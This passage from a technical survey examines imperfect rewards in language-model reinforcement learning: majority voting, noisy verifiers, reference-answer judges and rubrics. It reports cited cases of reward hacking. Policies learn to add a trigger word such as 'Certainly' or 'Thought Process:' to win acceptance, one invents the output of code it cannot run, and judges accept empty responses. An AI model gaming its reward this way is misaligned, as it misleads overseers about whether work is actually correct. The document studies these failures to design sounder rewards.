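Anyone who proposes a new reward that doesn't use answer labels therefore has to show that it beats random rewards, preferably on more than one model family. Majority voting beats them only narrowly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It raised the model's score by 27.1 points, six more than random rewards did and three more than deliberately wrong labels did.

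### How a majority vote becomes a reward

A majority-vote reward treats the model's most common answer as if it were the reference answer. *SeRL* (2025), a self-play method, writes the reward for answer $a_i$ as

$$R_i = \text{Verify}\big(a_i,\ \text{Maj}(a_1,\dots,a_n)\big),$$

where Maj picks the most frequent of the $n$ sampled answers and Verify gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Pu and colleagues' self-consistency reward is a softer version of this.

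In one MATH-500 problem, the task is to count the integers $n$ greater than 1 for which $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power. These are the divisors of 24 greater than 1, namely 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24, so the answer is 7. A solver that includes $n=1$ will get 8.

Suppose the correct answer is 7 and the model samples 16 answers, of which ten are 7, four are 8 and two are 6. The majority answer is 7, so the ten correct answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. GRPO then gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29, the same as if the rewards had come from an answer key.

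Now suppose ten answers are 8 and only four are 7, the correct answer. The same arithmetic gives the ten wrong answers +0.77 and the four correct ones −1.29. With an answer key, the correct answers would have received +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Rewarding the majority makes the model more likely to answer 8 the next time it gets the question, so the wrong answer will probably win that vote too, by a larger margin.

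*Co-RL* (2026) makes this precise for a question with one right and one wrong candidate answer. Let $p$ be the model's probability of giving the right one and $C$ the number of right answers among $K$ samples, with $K$ odd. Under GRPO with majority votes,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,p(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\text{sign}\!\left(C-\tfrac{K}{2}\right)\frac{\sqrt{C(K-C)}}{K}\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The sign term is +1 when the right answer wins the vote and −1 when it loses, and the square-root term is the standard deviation of the rewards. The whole expression is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below. At exactly one half the model is balanced, but any small departure grows. With 15 samples, a model that is right 60% of the time wins the vote on about 79% of occasions, and one that is right 40% of the time wins on only 21%.

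Real questions have many possible wrong answers, which usually helps the majority vote. If mistakes scatter while correct solutions agree, the right answer can win with far less than half the votes. The vote can fail when many samples make the same mistake, as with the forgotten $n=1$. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority was wrong far more often on harder questions, where the model has the most to learn.

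GRPO's normalisation makes it hard for the model to recover from a wrong majority answer. If 15 of 16 answers agree, each of the 15 gets an advantage of only +0.26, while the lone dissenter gets −3.87. *JURY-RL* (2026) derives the general result that, as agreement grows, the majority's advantage shrinks towards zero and the penalty for dissent increases. The dissenter may be the only correct answer left, in which case GRPO penalises it more strongly than it rewards any of the others. Once all 16 agree, learning on that question stops, whether the shared answer is right or wrong. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) models the process as a race between the leading answers and aims to predict when one locks in.

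### Why accuracy rises first and can collapse later

Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own most common answer can raise its accuracy considerably, even if no one supplies any correct answers. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions many times. On 70 of them, its most common answer is right, and it gives that answer 60% of the time. On the other 30, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the right one 20% of the time. Its average accuracy is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48%. If training makes the model give its most common answer every time, accuracy rises to 70%.

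The model also loses its right answers on the 30 hard questions, where 16 samples used to include at least one about 97% of the time and now never do. A later training stage with a real checker would have no right answers to reward on those questions. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states as a proposition that, under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer goes to 1, whether or not that answer is true. In its experiments with plain majority voting, performance collapses as training goes on.

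*SeRL* similarly describes the benefit as getting from one response the accuracy that used to take a vote over many. Training on one question influences the answers to others, since all of them change the same weights. Without that influence, the accuracy of the original model's vote would be the limit. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) builds on this interaction between questions to explain why majority votes can stand in for true rewards even when many individual votes are wrong. In its account, the outcome depends on whether the errors across a batch of questions share a common direction, because unrelated mistakes would largely cancel, while a mistake that recurs on many questions would add up.

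Formatting tricks are an example of a recurring error. *JURY-RL* points out that a model can maximise agreement by putting the same common symbol in every answer box. The vote is then unanimous on every question but provides no information about the correct answers.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues' *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) is commonly cited for both the gains and the risks of training without labels. Wu and colleagues list it among methods that report large gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, some of which match or beat training on true answers. They add that such methods fail to transfer to Llama or OLMo. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* cites the same work as evidence that training without labels can collapse. It also cites *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He and colleagues, 2026) as finding that such training can reinforce the model's own preferences.

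Some of the difference between success and collapse may come from when the model votes. In *Spurious Rewards*, the starting model voted once and the labels then stayed fixed, so wrong labels did damage but couldn't increase in number. In test-time reinforcement learning, which trains directly on the unlabelled test questions, the model votes again as it changes, which creates the feedback loop that the equation describes. Shao and colleagues tried this method on ten models, and it worked consistently on the Qwen models but often gave no gains on the others.

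### Answers that no one can count

Voting requires matching answers, but two good summaries of the same article may not share a sentence, so there is no most common summary to reward. *G-Zero* (2026) attempts self-play for open-ended writing without starting data or a judge to supply the training reward.

*G-Zero* still uses a language model as a judge in one of its evaluations, asking it which of two responses to an instruction people would prefer. The policy doesn't train on this judge's verdicts, but that is limited protection, since Zhou's policy also became more convincing to judges outside its training. A higher win rate shows that one language model prefers the new responses, and human readers or a factual check would be needed to show that they are better.

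### Can these rewards add anything new?

Random rewards and majority votes both reinforce what the model already produces. They can make a good habit more frequent, teach the model to use the expected format, or make it always give the answer that usually wins the vote. These gains may be enough for a developer who only wants more reliable answers from a model that is mostly right, but they are smaller when the model's habits are poor.

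The random arithmetic problems provide evidence that true rewards can improve a model more than random rewards can. Wu and colleagues recorded the best reward that the untrained Qwen model achieved in 16 attempts at each problem. Training on true rewards raised the model's ordinary performance above that level, but training on random rewards did not. The best of 16 attempts is only a rough measure of what a model can already do. Correct rewards also don't guarantee new ability, since Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not exceed its own best-of-16 level even with true rewards.

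The form of the reward matters too. Wu and colleagues used a graded score that rose as the answer got closer to the true value, because the model almost never hit the exact decimal and a right-or-wrong reward would have left it with little to learn from. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* concludes more generally that a sufficiently detailed and correct reward can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows, whereas a sparse reward works only if the model first happens to produce that behaviour. A majority vote can't provide such a detailed and correct reward for an answer that the model rarely gives, because it penalises rare answers.

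Several proposals still use voting but don't reward a model simply for agreeing with its own majority vote. *Co-RL* trains each model on the votes of a different one, which helps only where the other model's majority is right. *JURY-RL* uses the vote to propose an answer and a formal proof to decide whether to accept it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to answers that pass a check with an external tool, so a correct minority can outvote a more common wrong answer.

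## How much error in the reward can training tolerate?

A judge that is sometimes wrong can still improve a policy, as long as it accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. Youden's index, $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$, is the difference between these two rates. A calculation shows how it enters GRPO's update.

### From error rates to the training signal

Suppose a share $a$ of the policy's answers to a question is correct, and the judge gives each answer 1 or 0. The average reward is the pass rate $p = a\,\text{TPR} + (1-a)\,\text{FPR}$, which GRPO subtracts from every reward. A correct answer earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so the subtraction leaves

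$$\text{TPR} - p = (1-a)J \quad\text{and}\quad \text{FPR} - p = -aJ.$$

If a policy is right 20% of the time and its judge has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.35, then $J$ is 0.6 and the average reward is 0.47. Subtracting that average leaves +0.48 for correct answers and −0.12 for wrong ones, on average, compared with +0.80 and −0.20 under a perfect judge. The judge's errors therefore shrink the signal to 60% of its full size without changing its direction. At $J=0$ the signal disappears, and below zero training reinforces wrong answers.

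GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma$. In a large group this is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or about 0.50 here, so the average advantage is +0.96 for correct answers and −0.24 for wrong ones. With a perfect judge, $\sigma$ would be 0.40 and the advantages would be +2.0 and −0.5. The gap between correct and wrong answers, $J/\sigma$, is therefore 1.2 instead of 2.5, which is 48% of the full signal, compared with 60% before the division. If the policy were right half the time, the same judge would preserve 63%. Dividing by $\sigma$ changes how fast the policy learns but can't reverse the direction, because $\sigma$ is positive.

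### What random errors do

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this signal into a prediction about a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, accuracy on a question changes as

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,a^2(1-a)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $J$ is positive, accuracy climbs towards 100%, however slowly. If $J$ is negative, accuracy falls towards zero. The policy must get the question right at least occasionally to begin with, and there must be no penalty for drifting from the reference model. With such a penalty, training settles somewhere between the reference model's accuracy and 100%, at a point that depends on $J$.

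They tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the verdicts of the unit tests. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. These are the averages of five runs after 1,410 steps:

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
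| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The observed threshold matches the theory. The claim that errors affect only the speed of learning is less secure, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. At $J=0.7$, a developer with a fixed training budget would have lost more than a quarter of the gain. The theory also does not explain why coin-toss rewards, which have a $J$ of zero, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Spurious Rewards*.

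The two rows with $J=0.3$ differ by 1.4 points, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are often more damaging than false negatives. Dividing by $\sigma$ may be one reason. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, $J/\sigma$ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. These values are for large groups, and the difference is smaller in the experiment's groups of eight. At 90% accuracy the order reverses, with 0.68 for only false negatives and 1.76 for only false positives, so this explanation applies to questions that the policy usually gets wrong.

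Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. Each time a problem came up, they randomly decided, at a set rate, whether to invert every test result for the whole group of answers. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average score on 90 validation problems stayed within 1 point of the 89.0 reached with no inversions. At 30% it was about 2 points lower, and from 40% it fell sharply. The evidence is weaker than the title suggests, because the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and they claim no general threshold.

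Inverting a whole group reverses every advantage in it. At a rate of 20%, four updates in five push the right way and one pushes the wrong way with equal force, which leaves 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the signal, the same $J$ as in the worked example. Flipping answers individually scrambles the ranking within each group and appears to do more damage. At a 10% error rate, where $J$ is 0.8 in every case, the best score was 89.1 with whole groups inverted, 86.4 with separate flips for each answer and 85.4 with separate flips for each test. The last two figures come from only two runs each, but they suggest that the outcome depends on more than $J$, even when errors are random.

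Tolerance also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% on clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although the $J$ of 0.4 at that error rate predicts only slower learning. Another study in their survey, which used a fixed budget and a penalty for drift, found losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. Self-play has tolerated less error than training on fixed questions.

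### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows the judge's error rates can undo them on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. Their backward correction replaces the reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r-\text{FPR}}{J}.$$

For the judge in the worked example, an accepted answer now earns 1.08 and a rejected one −0.58. Correct answers average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0, as they would under a perfect judge. The correction adds noise when $J$ is small. At $J=0.1$, accepting an answer instead of rejecting it changes its reward by 10.

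The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It multiplies the update for each accepted answer by FNR and the update for each rejected answer by FNR − 1. With an FNR of 0.05, these weights are +0.05 and −0.95. They average to zero over correct answers and to −0.6, or $-J$, over wrong ones, so the policy learns by making wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for the right ones. Cai and colleagues estimate the FNR during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected and counting how many it accepts.

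The backward correction subtracts one constant from the reward and divides by another. GRPO's normalisation cancels both, so applying the correction before normalisation would have no effect. Cai and colleagues therefore insert their corrected values afterwards.

With a real rule-based checker and four small models, the forward correction raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone. Rewards taken directly from a language-model judge gave results 1.2 to 11.5 points below the checker's.

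They also tried synthetic errors that depended on the answer's format. The false-positive rate was 20% for all formats, while the false-negative rate was 5% for standard formats and 45% for others, such as decimals. $J$ was therefore at least 0.35 for every format, yet training without correction lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. The drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that any positive $J$ leads to improvement, and it shows that an average error rate can hide important differences between kinds of answer.

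The corrections work in fewer cases than these results suggest. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, in a study where the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes. They found no test of either correction against an error that the policy can learn to trigger.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on the question or the wording. The probability of a systematic error also depends on some other feature of the question or answer, so the policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature.

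Suppose a judge is perfect except that it accepts every answer containing the word "Certainly". If 2% of the policy's wrong answers contain it, the FPR is 0.02 and $J$ is 0.98. But an answer with the word always gets a reward of 1, while an answer without it gets 1 only when it is correct, perhaps 20% of the time, so GRPO reinforces the word. Once every answer contains it, the FPR is 1, $J$ is zero, all the rewards are equal and learning stops. The judge hasn't changed, but the developer measured $J$ on a mix of answers that the policy no longer produces. The $J$ of Zhou's self-judge fell in this way from about 0.31 to 0.06.

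Egashira and colleagues ran this experiment on sums of decimal numbers, adding known errors to an exact checker. With the clean checker, two small models improved from about 20% accuracy to about 90%. Moderate random errors delayed this improvement but hardly changed the final accuracy. Systematic false negatives had the same effect, even in an extreme case where the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. In that case, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo3-7B inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to err, and then it also learned to add.

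False positives had worse effects. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the true sum, its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps and progress stalled. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true sum produced even worse results, although it accepted strictly fewer wrong answers. It rewarded the policy for consistently overestimating or underestimating.

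Gupta and Joshi report that training with a checker that accepted any answer containing "Certainly" also plateaued, at 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for the clean checker. With "python" as the trigger, accuracy fell to 0.6%. The policy that learned to write "Certainly" still worked through the arithmetic, while the one that learned to write "python" produced code it could not run and then invented the output.

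To compare triggers, Egashira and colleagues average the advantages that a perfect checker would have given to the answers containing trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t} A^*(y_i),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of those answers and $A^*$ is the true advantage. A trigger with a positive $C(t)$ tends to appear in correct answers, and rewarding it usually led to a plateau. A trigger with a negative $C(t)$ led to collapse if the policy already used it often, but tended to die out if it was rare. Calculating $C(t)$ requires a trusted checker and a guess at what the trigger might be, which limits its use as a warning.

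Model judges also have triggers. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which its judge tended to accept. Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with language models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 87.1. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 70.4 and then fell to 65.2 while the scores the judge gave it rose. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results, so false negatives do not explain the difference. Plesner and colleagues did only one run per judge and did not establish what the policy had exploited.

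### A test suite with holes in it

Unit tests can also repeat their errors, since a wrong program that passes a weak set of tests once will pass it every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect of such errors in an experiment with a hypothesis and margin fixed in advance. Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 Python tasks for 400 steps, with five seeds each. One version was rewarded for passing the tests that come with the MBPP benchmark, about three per task, and the other for passing about 105 automatically generated tests per task.

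The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. Zhang then used the larger sets of tests to score performance on 292 unseen tasks, where the policy trained on the weaker tests was only 0.2 points worse. The upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set beforehand. This is good evidence that the weaker tests did not cause a large loss in that setting. It is weaker evidence that they did no harm, because training added only about 2 points in either version, and a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of that gain.

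The policy did not exploit these holes. The share of false positives did not grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs. One possible reason is that the holes differed from task to task, so no single habit could earn extra reward everywhere, as "Certainly" could. Also, when a group contained both correct programs and wrong ones that passed, they earned equal rewards, so GRPO did not favor the wrong ones. These explanations are exploratory, and larger models or longer runs might behave differently.

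Zhang also tested a low-compute way to find gaps in the original tests. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. That count closely predicted where false positives would appear (a rank correlation of 0.80). On the tasks it flagged, 46% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2% on the others. The results were similar for two other small models.

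The larger set of tests was also imperfect. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed these tests, and could confirm only about 48% as wrong. Many of the others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

### What decides between delay and failure

Gupta and Joshi's main conclusion from 58 studies is that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that the policy can find and reproduce can stall or destroy learning, sometimes even when they are very rare at first. Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger usually do limited or gradual damage, as with Zhang's test suites. In a study that replaced correct reference answers with the model's own mistakes, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Differences in the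 kind of error explain much of the apparent conflict between findings that imperfect rewards are good enough and findings that they are destructive.

Whether the policy finds an error in the reward depends partly on what it already tends to write. In one experiment in the survey, six models first learned from examples that included a little cheating on tests. During reinforcement learning, two Qwen models then learned to cheat, while Llama-3.1-8B cheated little or not at all. The training setup also matters, because a fixed training budget or a penalty for drift can turn a delay into a permanent loss, and cheating becomes more likely when honest rewards are scarce.

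No single error rate can therefore serve as a safe limit. In one study that Gupta and Joshi include, judges with 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse and judges with 92% or more improved it, but these figures are at best a rough guide for similar tasks. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, and testing model judges with adversarial answers. For a rubric, this means measuring the error rates separately for each criterion. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used Qwen, so nearly all the evidence comes from one family of models.

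Occasional use of a trusted checker can limit the damage from a faulty judge, even if the judge itself isn't fixed. When Egashira and colleagues used the true checker on one step in ten, most of the runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the collapse required using it on half the steps. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger in every answer, so the faulty checker gave every answer full marks and no longer affected the update. The policy then learned only from the steps that used the true checker.

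## What does a reference answer add, and when is it not enough?

Most open-ended tasks have no trusted checker, but many have a reference answer that someone has already written. A judge given that answer only has to decide whether a response means the same thing, which Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* is usually easier than knowing what is correct. On the bicarbonate question, a judge with the reference must recognise that "three 50 mEq ampoules" is 150 mEq, but it doesn't need to know how to treat acidosis.

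Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-4 compare two models' answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and counted how often it called a wrong answer correct. With an ordinary prompt, it did so in 14 of 20 judgements. Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to six, but it often copied the mistake from the answers it was grading. Adding a reference answer cut them to three. GPT-4 had written that reference itself in a separate call, without seeing the answers being graded, so the improvement came from comparing them with the reference, not from outside information. Zhou's blind solving uses the same idea.

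### From exact match to reading both answers

The simplest comparison is exact match, which accepts an answer only if its text is identical to the reference. In an example from Cai and colleagues, the reference is 448/15625 and the model answers 0.028672. Exact match rejects this answer even though the two numbers are equal. Symbolic checkers handle such cases by parsing both answers as mathematical expressions and testing whether they are equivalent.

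These programs still reject many correct answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop, and ran them through four common checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. In the default configuration of Math-Verify, a widely used library, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, so most of the fixes would be simple. Another checker allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. Xin didn't measure how often real policies write such answers or how the errors affect training.

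Rule-based checkers reject many more correct answers outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which at least 99% of the maths answers the checkers accepted were correct. The checkers rejected 7 to 14% of correct maths answers, but 42 to 65% of correct answers to general science questions.

A language model can compare an answer with the reference and recognise a paraphrase, but it also accepts some wrong answers. On 500 maths problems, Cai and colleagues found that a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while a model judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. Some developers therefore run the rule first and use a model to check only the answers the rule rejects. The model can still accept wrong answers, but it can't reject correct answers that the rule has accepted. Gupta and Joshi report that two versions of this design improved the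 trained policy by 2.3 to 2.8 points over the rule alone.

Other methods use the reference without a judge, rewarding the policy according to the probability it gives to the reference answer after its own reasoning. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time with this method, compared with 61% for a rule and 69% for a model judge. The method still gives too little credit to correct paraphrases, because it measures the probability of one particular wording.

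### Comparison across subjects

Su and colleagues tested comparison judges on Chinese school mathematics and on college exam questions from at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics. Only 60.3% of the maths problems and 45.4% of the exam questions had answers a rule could check. Their judge answered yes or no after seeing the question, the reference answer and only the last line of the policy's response.

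Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o mostly agreed on these comparisons, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.86. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Two models can agree and both be wrong, so comparison with human labels is a useful further check. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) later used their own human labels on 500 answers to check judges, and found a kappa of 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.90 for GPT-4o.

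Using a 72-billion-parameter judge for every answer is expensive, so Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate it. They collected 160,000 of the large judge's verdicts on answers that a policy wrote during reinforcement learning, which exposed the small judge to the uneven formatting it would meet in use. They then trained policies on growing amounts of data with either the small judge or a rule that accepted any response containing the reference text:

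| Training questions | Maths, rule | Maths, trained judge | Exams, rule | Exams, trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2% | 63.4% | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 60,000 | 63.1% | 63.6% | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| 100,000 | 51.7% | 65.0% | 16.9% | 35.0% |

The judge's advantage is large, but the comparison favours it in two ways. The maths references averaged 34 to 54 words, which a correct response would rarely repeat word for word, so the rule was a weak baseline. The small judge was also trained on verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B, which graded the final test. Some of the measured gain could therefore come from the policy learning to write answers that this grader accepts.

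Comparing answers with the reference more accurately doesn't always produce a much better policy. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, a trained judge that classified answers far more accurately than Math-Verify but improved the policy by only 0.8 points when it supplied the reward.

### Judges that accept an empty answer

A judge may not use the reference answer it is given. In the training run by Zhao and colleagues mentioned earlier, nearly all of the policy's outputs became one stock phrase. The Qwen2.5-72B judge kept accepting that phrase even though it was given the reference answer every time.

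They then tested ten responses with no content on a range of judges and five sets of questions. Averaged over the responses and question sets, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 67% of them, GPT-4o 15% and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, 6%. On grade-school maths, where the references are plain numbers, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 88%.

Removing the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference, cut that 88% to zero. A judge given the question may solve it, match its own solution to the reference and accept the response even though the policy contributed nothing. On more general reasoning questions, removing the question only reduced acceptance from 62% to 50%, and the judge often needs the question to understand the answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a vote over five verdicts wasn't a reliable defence either. On grade-school maths, it raised the acceptance rate of a 7-billion-parameter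 Qwen judge from 13% to 88%.

Retraining the judge worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from Su and colleagues' training data, generated new solutions and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually states a plan without answering the question. They labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to the original 160,000 examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and 2.9% in the worst case. Its agreement with human labels was 0.90, about the same as the 0.91 of Su and colleagues' judge, so it had not just learned to reject more often.

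According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested this retrained judge inside reinforcement learning, where a policy could find different empty responses. A similar defence in another study prevented collapse during training, but a new search still found inputs that the hardened judges accepted 9 to 31% of the time.

Judges can also disregard a reference that contradicts the answer they would have given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the references with different answers and told judges to grade against the replacements. The judges graded less accurately, except when the replacement matched the answer they would have given. A reference is most valuable when the judge is confidently wrong, so this failure removes the outside information when it is most needed.

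### A good answer that differs from the reference

Many open questions have more than one correct answer. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) uses the request to name three cities in Europe and proposes that an equally valid set of cities should score as high as an exact match. Suppose the reference is "Paris, Rome, Berlin" and the policy writes four answers. Su and colleagues' containment rule gives 1 if the reference text appears in the answer. They also tried a graded rule, Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words the two texts share by the number of different words in both:

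| Answer | Quality | Containment | Jaccard | GRPO advantage from Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, Paris, Rome | Correct | 0 | 1.00 | +1.07 |
| Paris, Rome, Berlin, Cairo | One city is not in Europe | 1 | 0.75 | +0.39 |
| Paris, Rome | Incomplete | 0 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| Lisbon, Vienna, Oslo | Correct | 0 | 0 | −1.63 |

The containment rule rewards only the answer with a false item. Jaccard similarity credits the reordered list but gives the other correct answer the lowest score, so training would push the policy towards the three cities that the reference's author happened to choose.

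A model judge that accepts only answers matching the reference would also reject Lisbon, Vienna and Oslo. If the developer instead told it to accept any valid answer, the judge would need to know which cities are in Europe. That is easy, but on a medical or legal question the judge would again be relying on its own knowledge for every answer that differs from the reference. Developers can instead supply several references, or use the reference to write a rubric of what any good answer must contain.

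In practice, judges are sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient on such questions. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of Korean legal questions, a judge agreed with human graders 88% of the time. When the official answer was short, it tended to penalise more specific responses. It also often accepted generic answers that left out a necessary detail, such as the name of the responsible ministry. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a judge that gave 0 to a largely correct answer about a type of tumour because it lacked secondary details, but gave 1 to a list that matched only one of the reference's four medical conditions.

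A reference answer can be too narrow when the question is ambiguous. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 reference-based verdicts by hand and found one error, where the judge had ignored the reference and accepted a reasonable answer to another reading of the question. Grading strictly against the reference would have penalised the policy for a sensible interpretation.

Whether this narrowing matters depends on the task. *ARES* (2026) trained policies on the same data with different rewards. Rewarding similarity to a reference answer gave the best score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, but the lowest average across all the benchmarks. A single reference seems to work well when the test favours the same content as the reference, but badly when good answers vary.

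### The right answer for the wrong reason

Comparing final answers leaves the reasoning unchecked. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model is given a picture of magnets and picks the correct option, but its explanation has two magnets attracting when the picture shows them repelling. Su and colleagues' judge would not detect this error because it reads only the last line.

Training can make correct answers with inconsistent reasoning more common. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) rewarded a model for correct answers to questions about images. Accuracy rose, but the share of answers that were both correct and supported by their reasoning did not, because many more correct answers had inconsistent reasoning. That share was 47.4% after training on correctness alone and 54.7% when the reward also ranked the correct answers by their reasoning.

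Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) shows that adding wrong options lowers the chance that flawed reasoning earns a reward. *FAPO* (2025), however, found that rewarding correct answers reached through flawed reasoning sped up learning while the model could not yet produce fully correct solutions, though it argues that doing so may slow learning later.

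### Where the reference comes from

A reward based on a reference answer can't be more trustworthy than that answer. Human experts wrote the exam answers that Su and colleagues used, so a match means the policy agrees with someone who knows the subject. Such answers can still be wrong or incomplete. Gupta and Joshi report annotation errors in 62% of a sample of questions that ask for database queries. In another case, researchers collected a model's supposedly wrong answers and found that 16.4% were correct.

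Reusing a reference for a different kind of question can also make it incomplete. Su and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into open ones by deleting the wrong options. "Which of these is a noble gas?" has one answer when argon is the only noble gas on the list, but several without the list. A better judge can't repair a wrong reference. The only remedy in Gupta and Joshi's survey was rechecking the labels.

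Documents can supply many more reference answers, but a match means that an answer agrees with the source, which may be outdated or mistaken. Su and colleagues also trained on one set of questions with answers taken from web text and another with answers written by language models. Their judge beat the containment rule by about 10 points on both. But the test answers came from the same sources as the training answers, so these scores measure agreement with the source and can't show whether the source was right.

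**A stronger model** can write a reference for almost any question, but a match then shows only that the policy agrees with that model, including any mistakes it makes. The reference can also be too good for the policy to learn from. *QUEST* (2026), which trains a policy to write research reports, first scored reports against a rubric alone, and about half received nearly full marks. It then had a stronger model write a reference report for each question and gave the policy a reward of 1 for beating it, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The policy lost almost every comparison, so nearly all the rewards were zero and it had almost nothing to learn from.

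## How is an open-ended answer broken into parts that can be checked?

A rubric is less narrow than a single reference answer, because it lists what any good answer needs without prescribing the wording. How well a rubric works as a reward depends on where its criteria come from, how the judge reaches a verdict on each one and how the verdicts are combined into one number.

### Where the criteria come from

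Experts can write the criteria by hand, as physicians did for HealthBench, but this is too slow for tens of thousands of training questions. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o and o3-mini write 7 to 20 criteria per question from its reference answer. To see how much the reference contributed, they trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench questions with different rewards and tested them on 1,000 others:

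| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge rates the answer without a reference | 23.9% |
| Judge rates the answer against the reference | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric based on the reference | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

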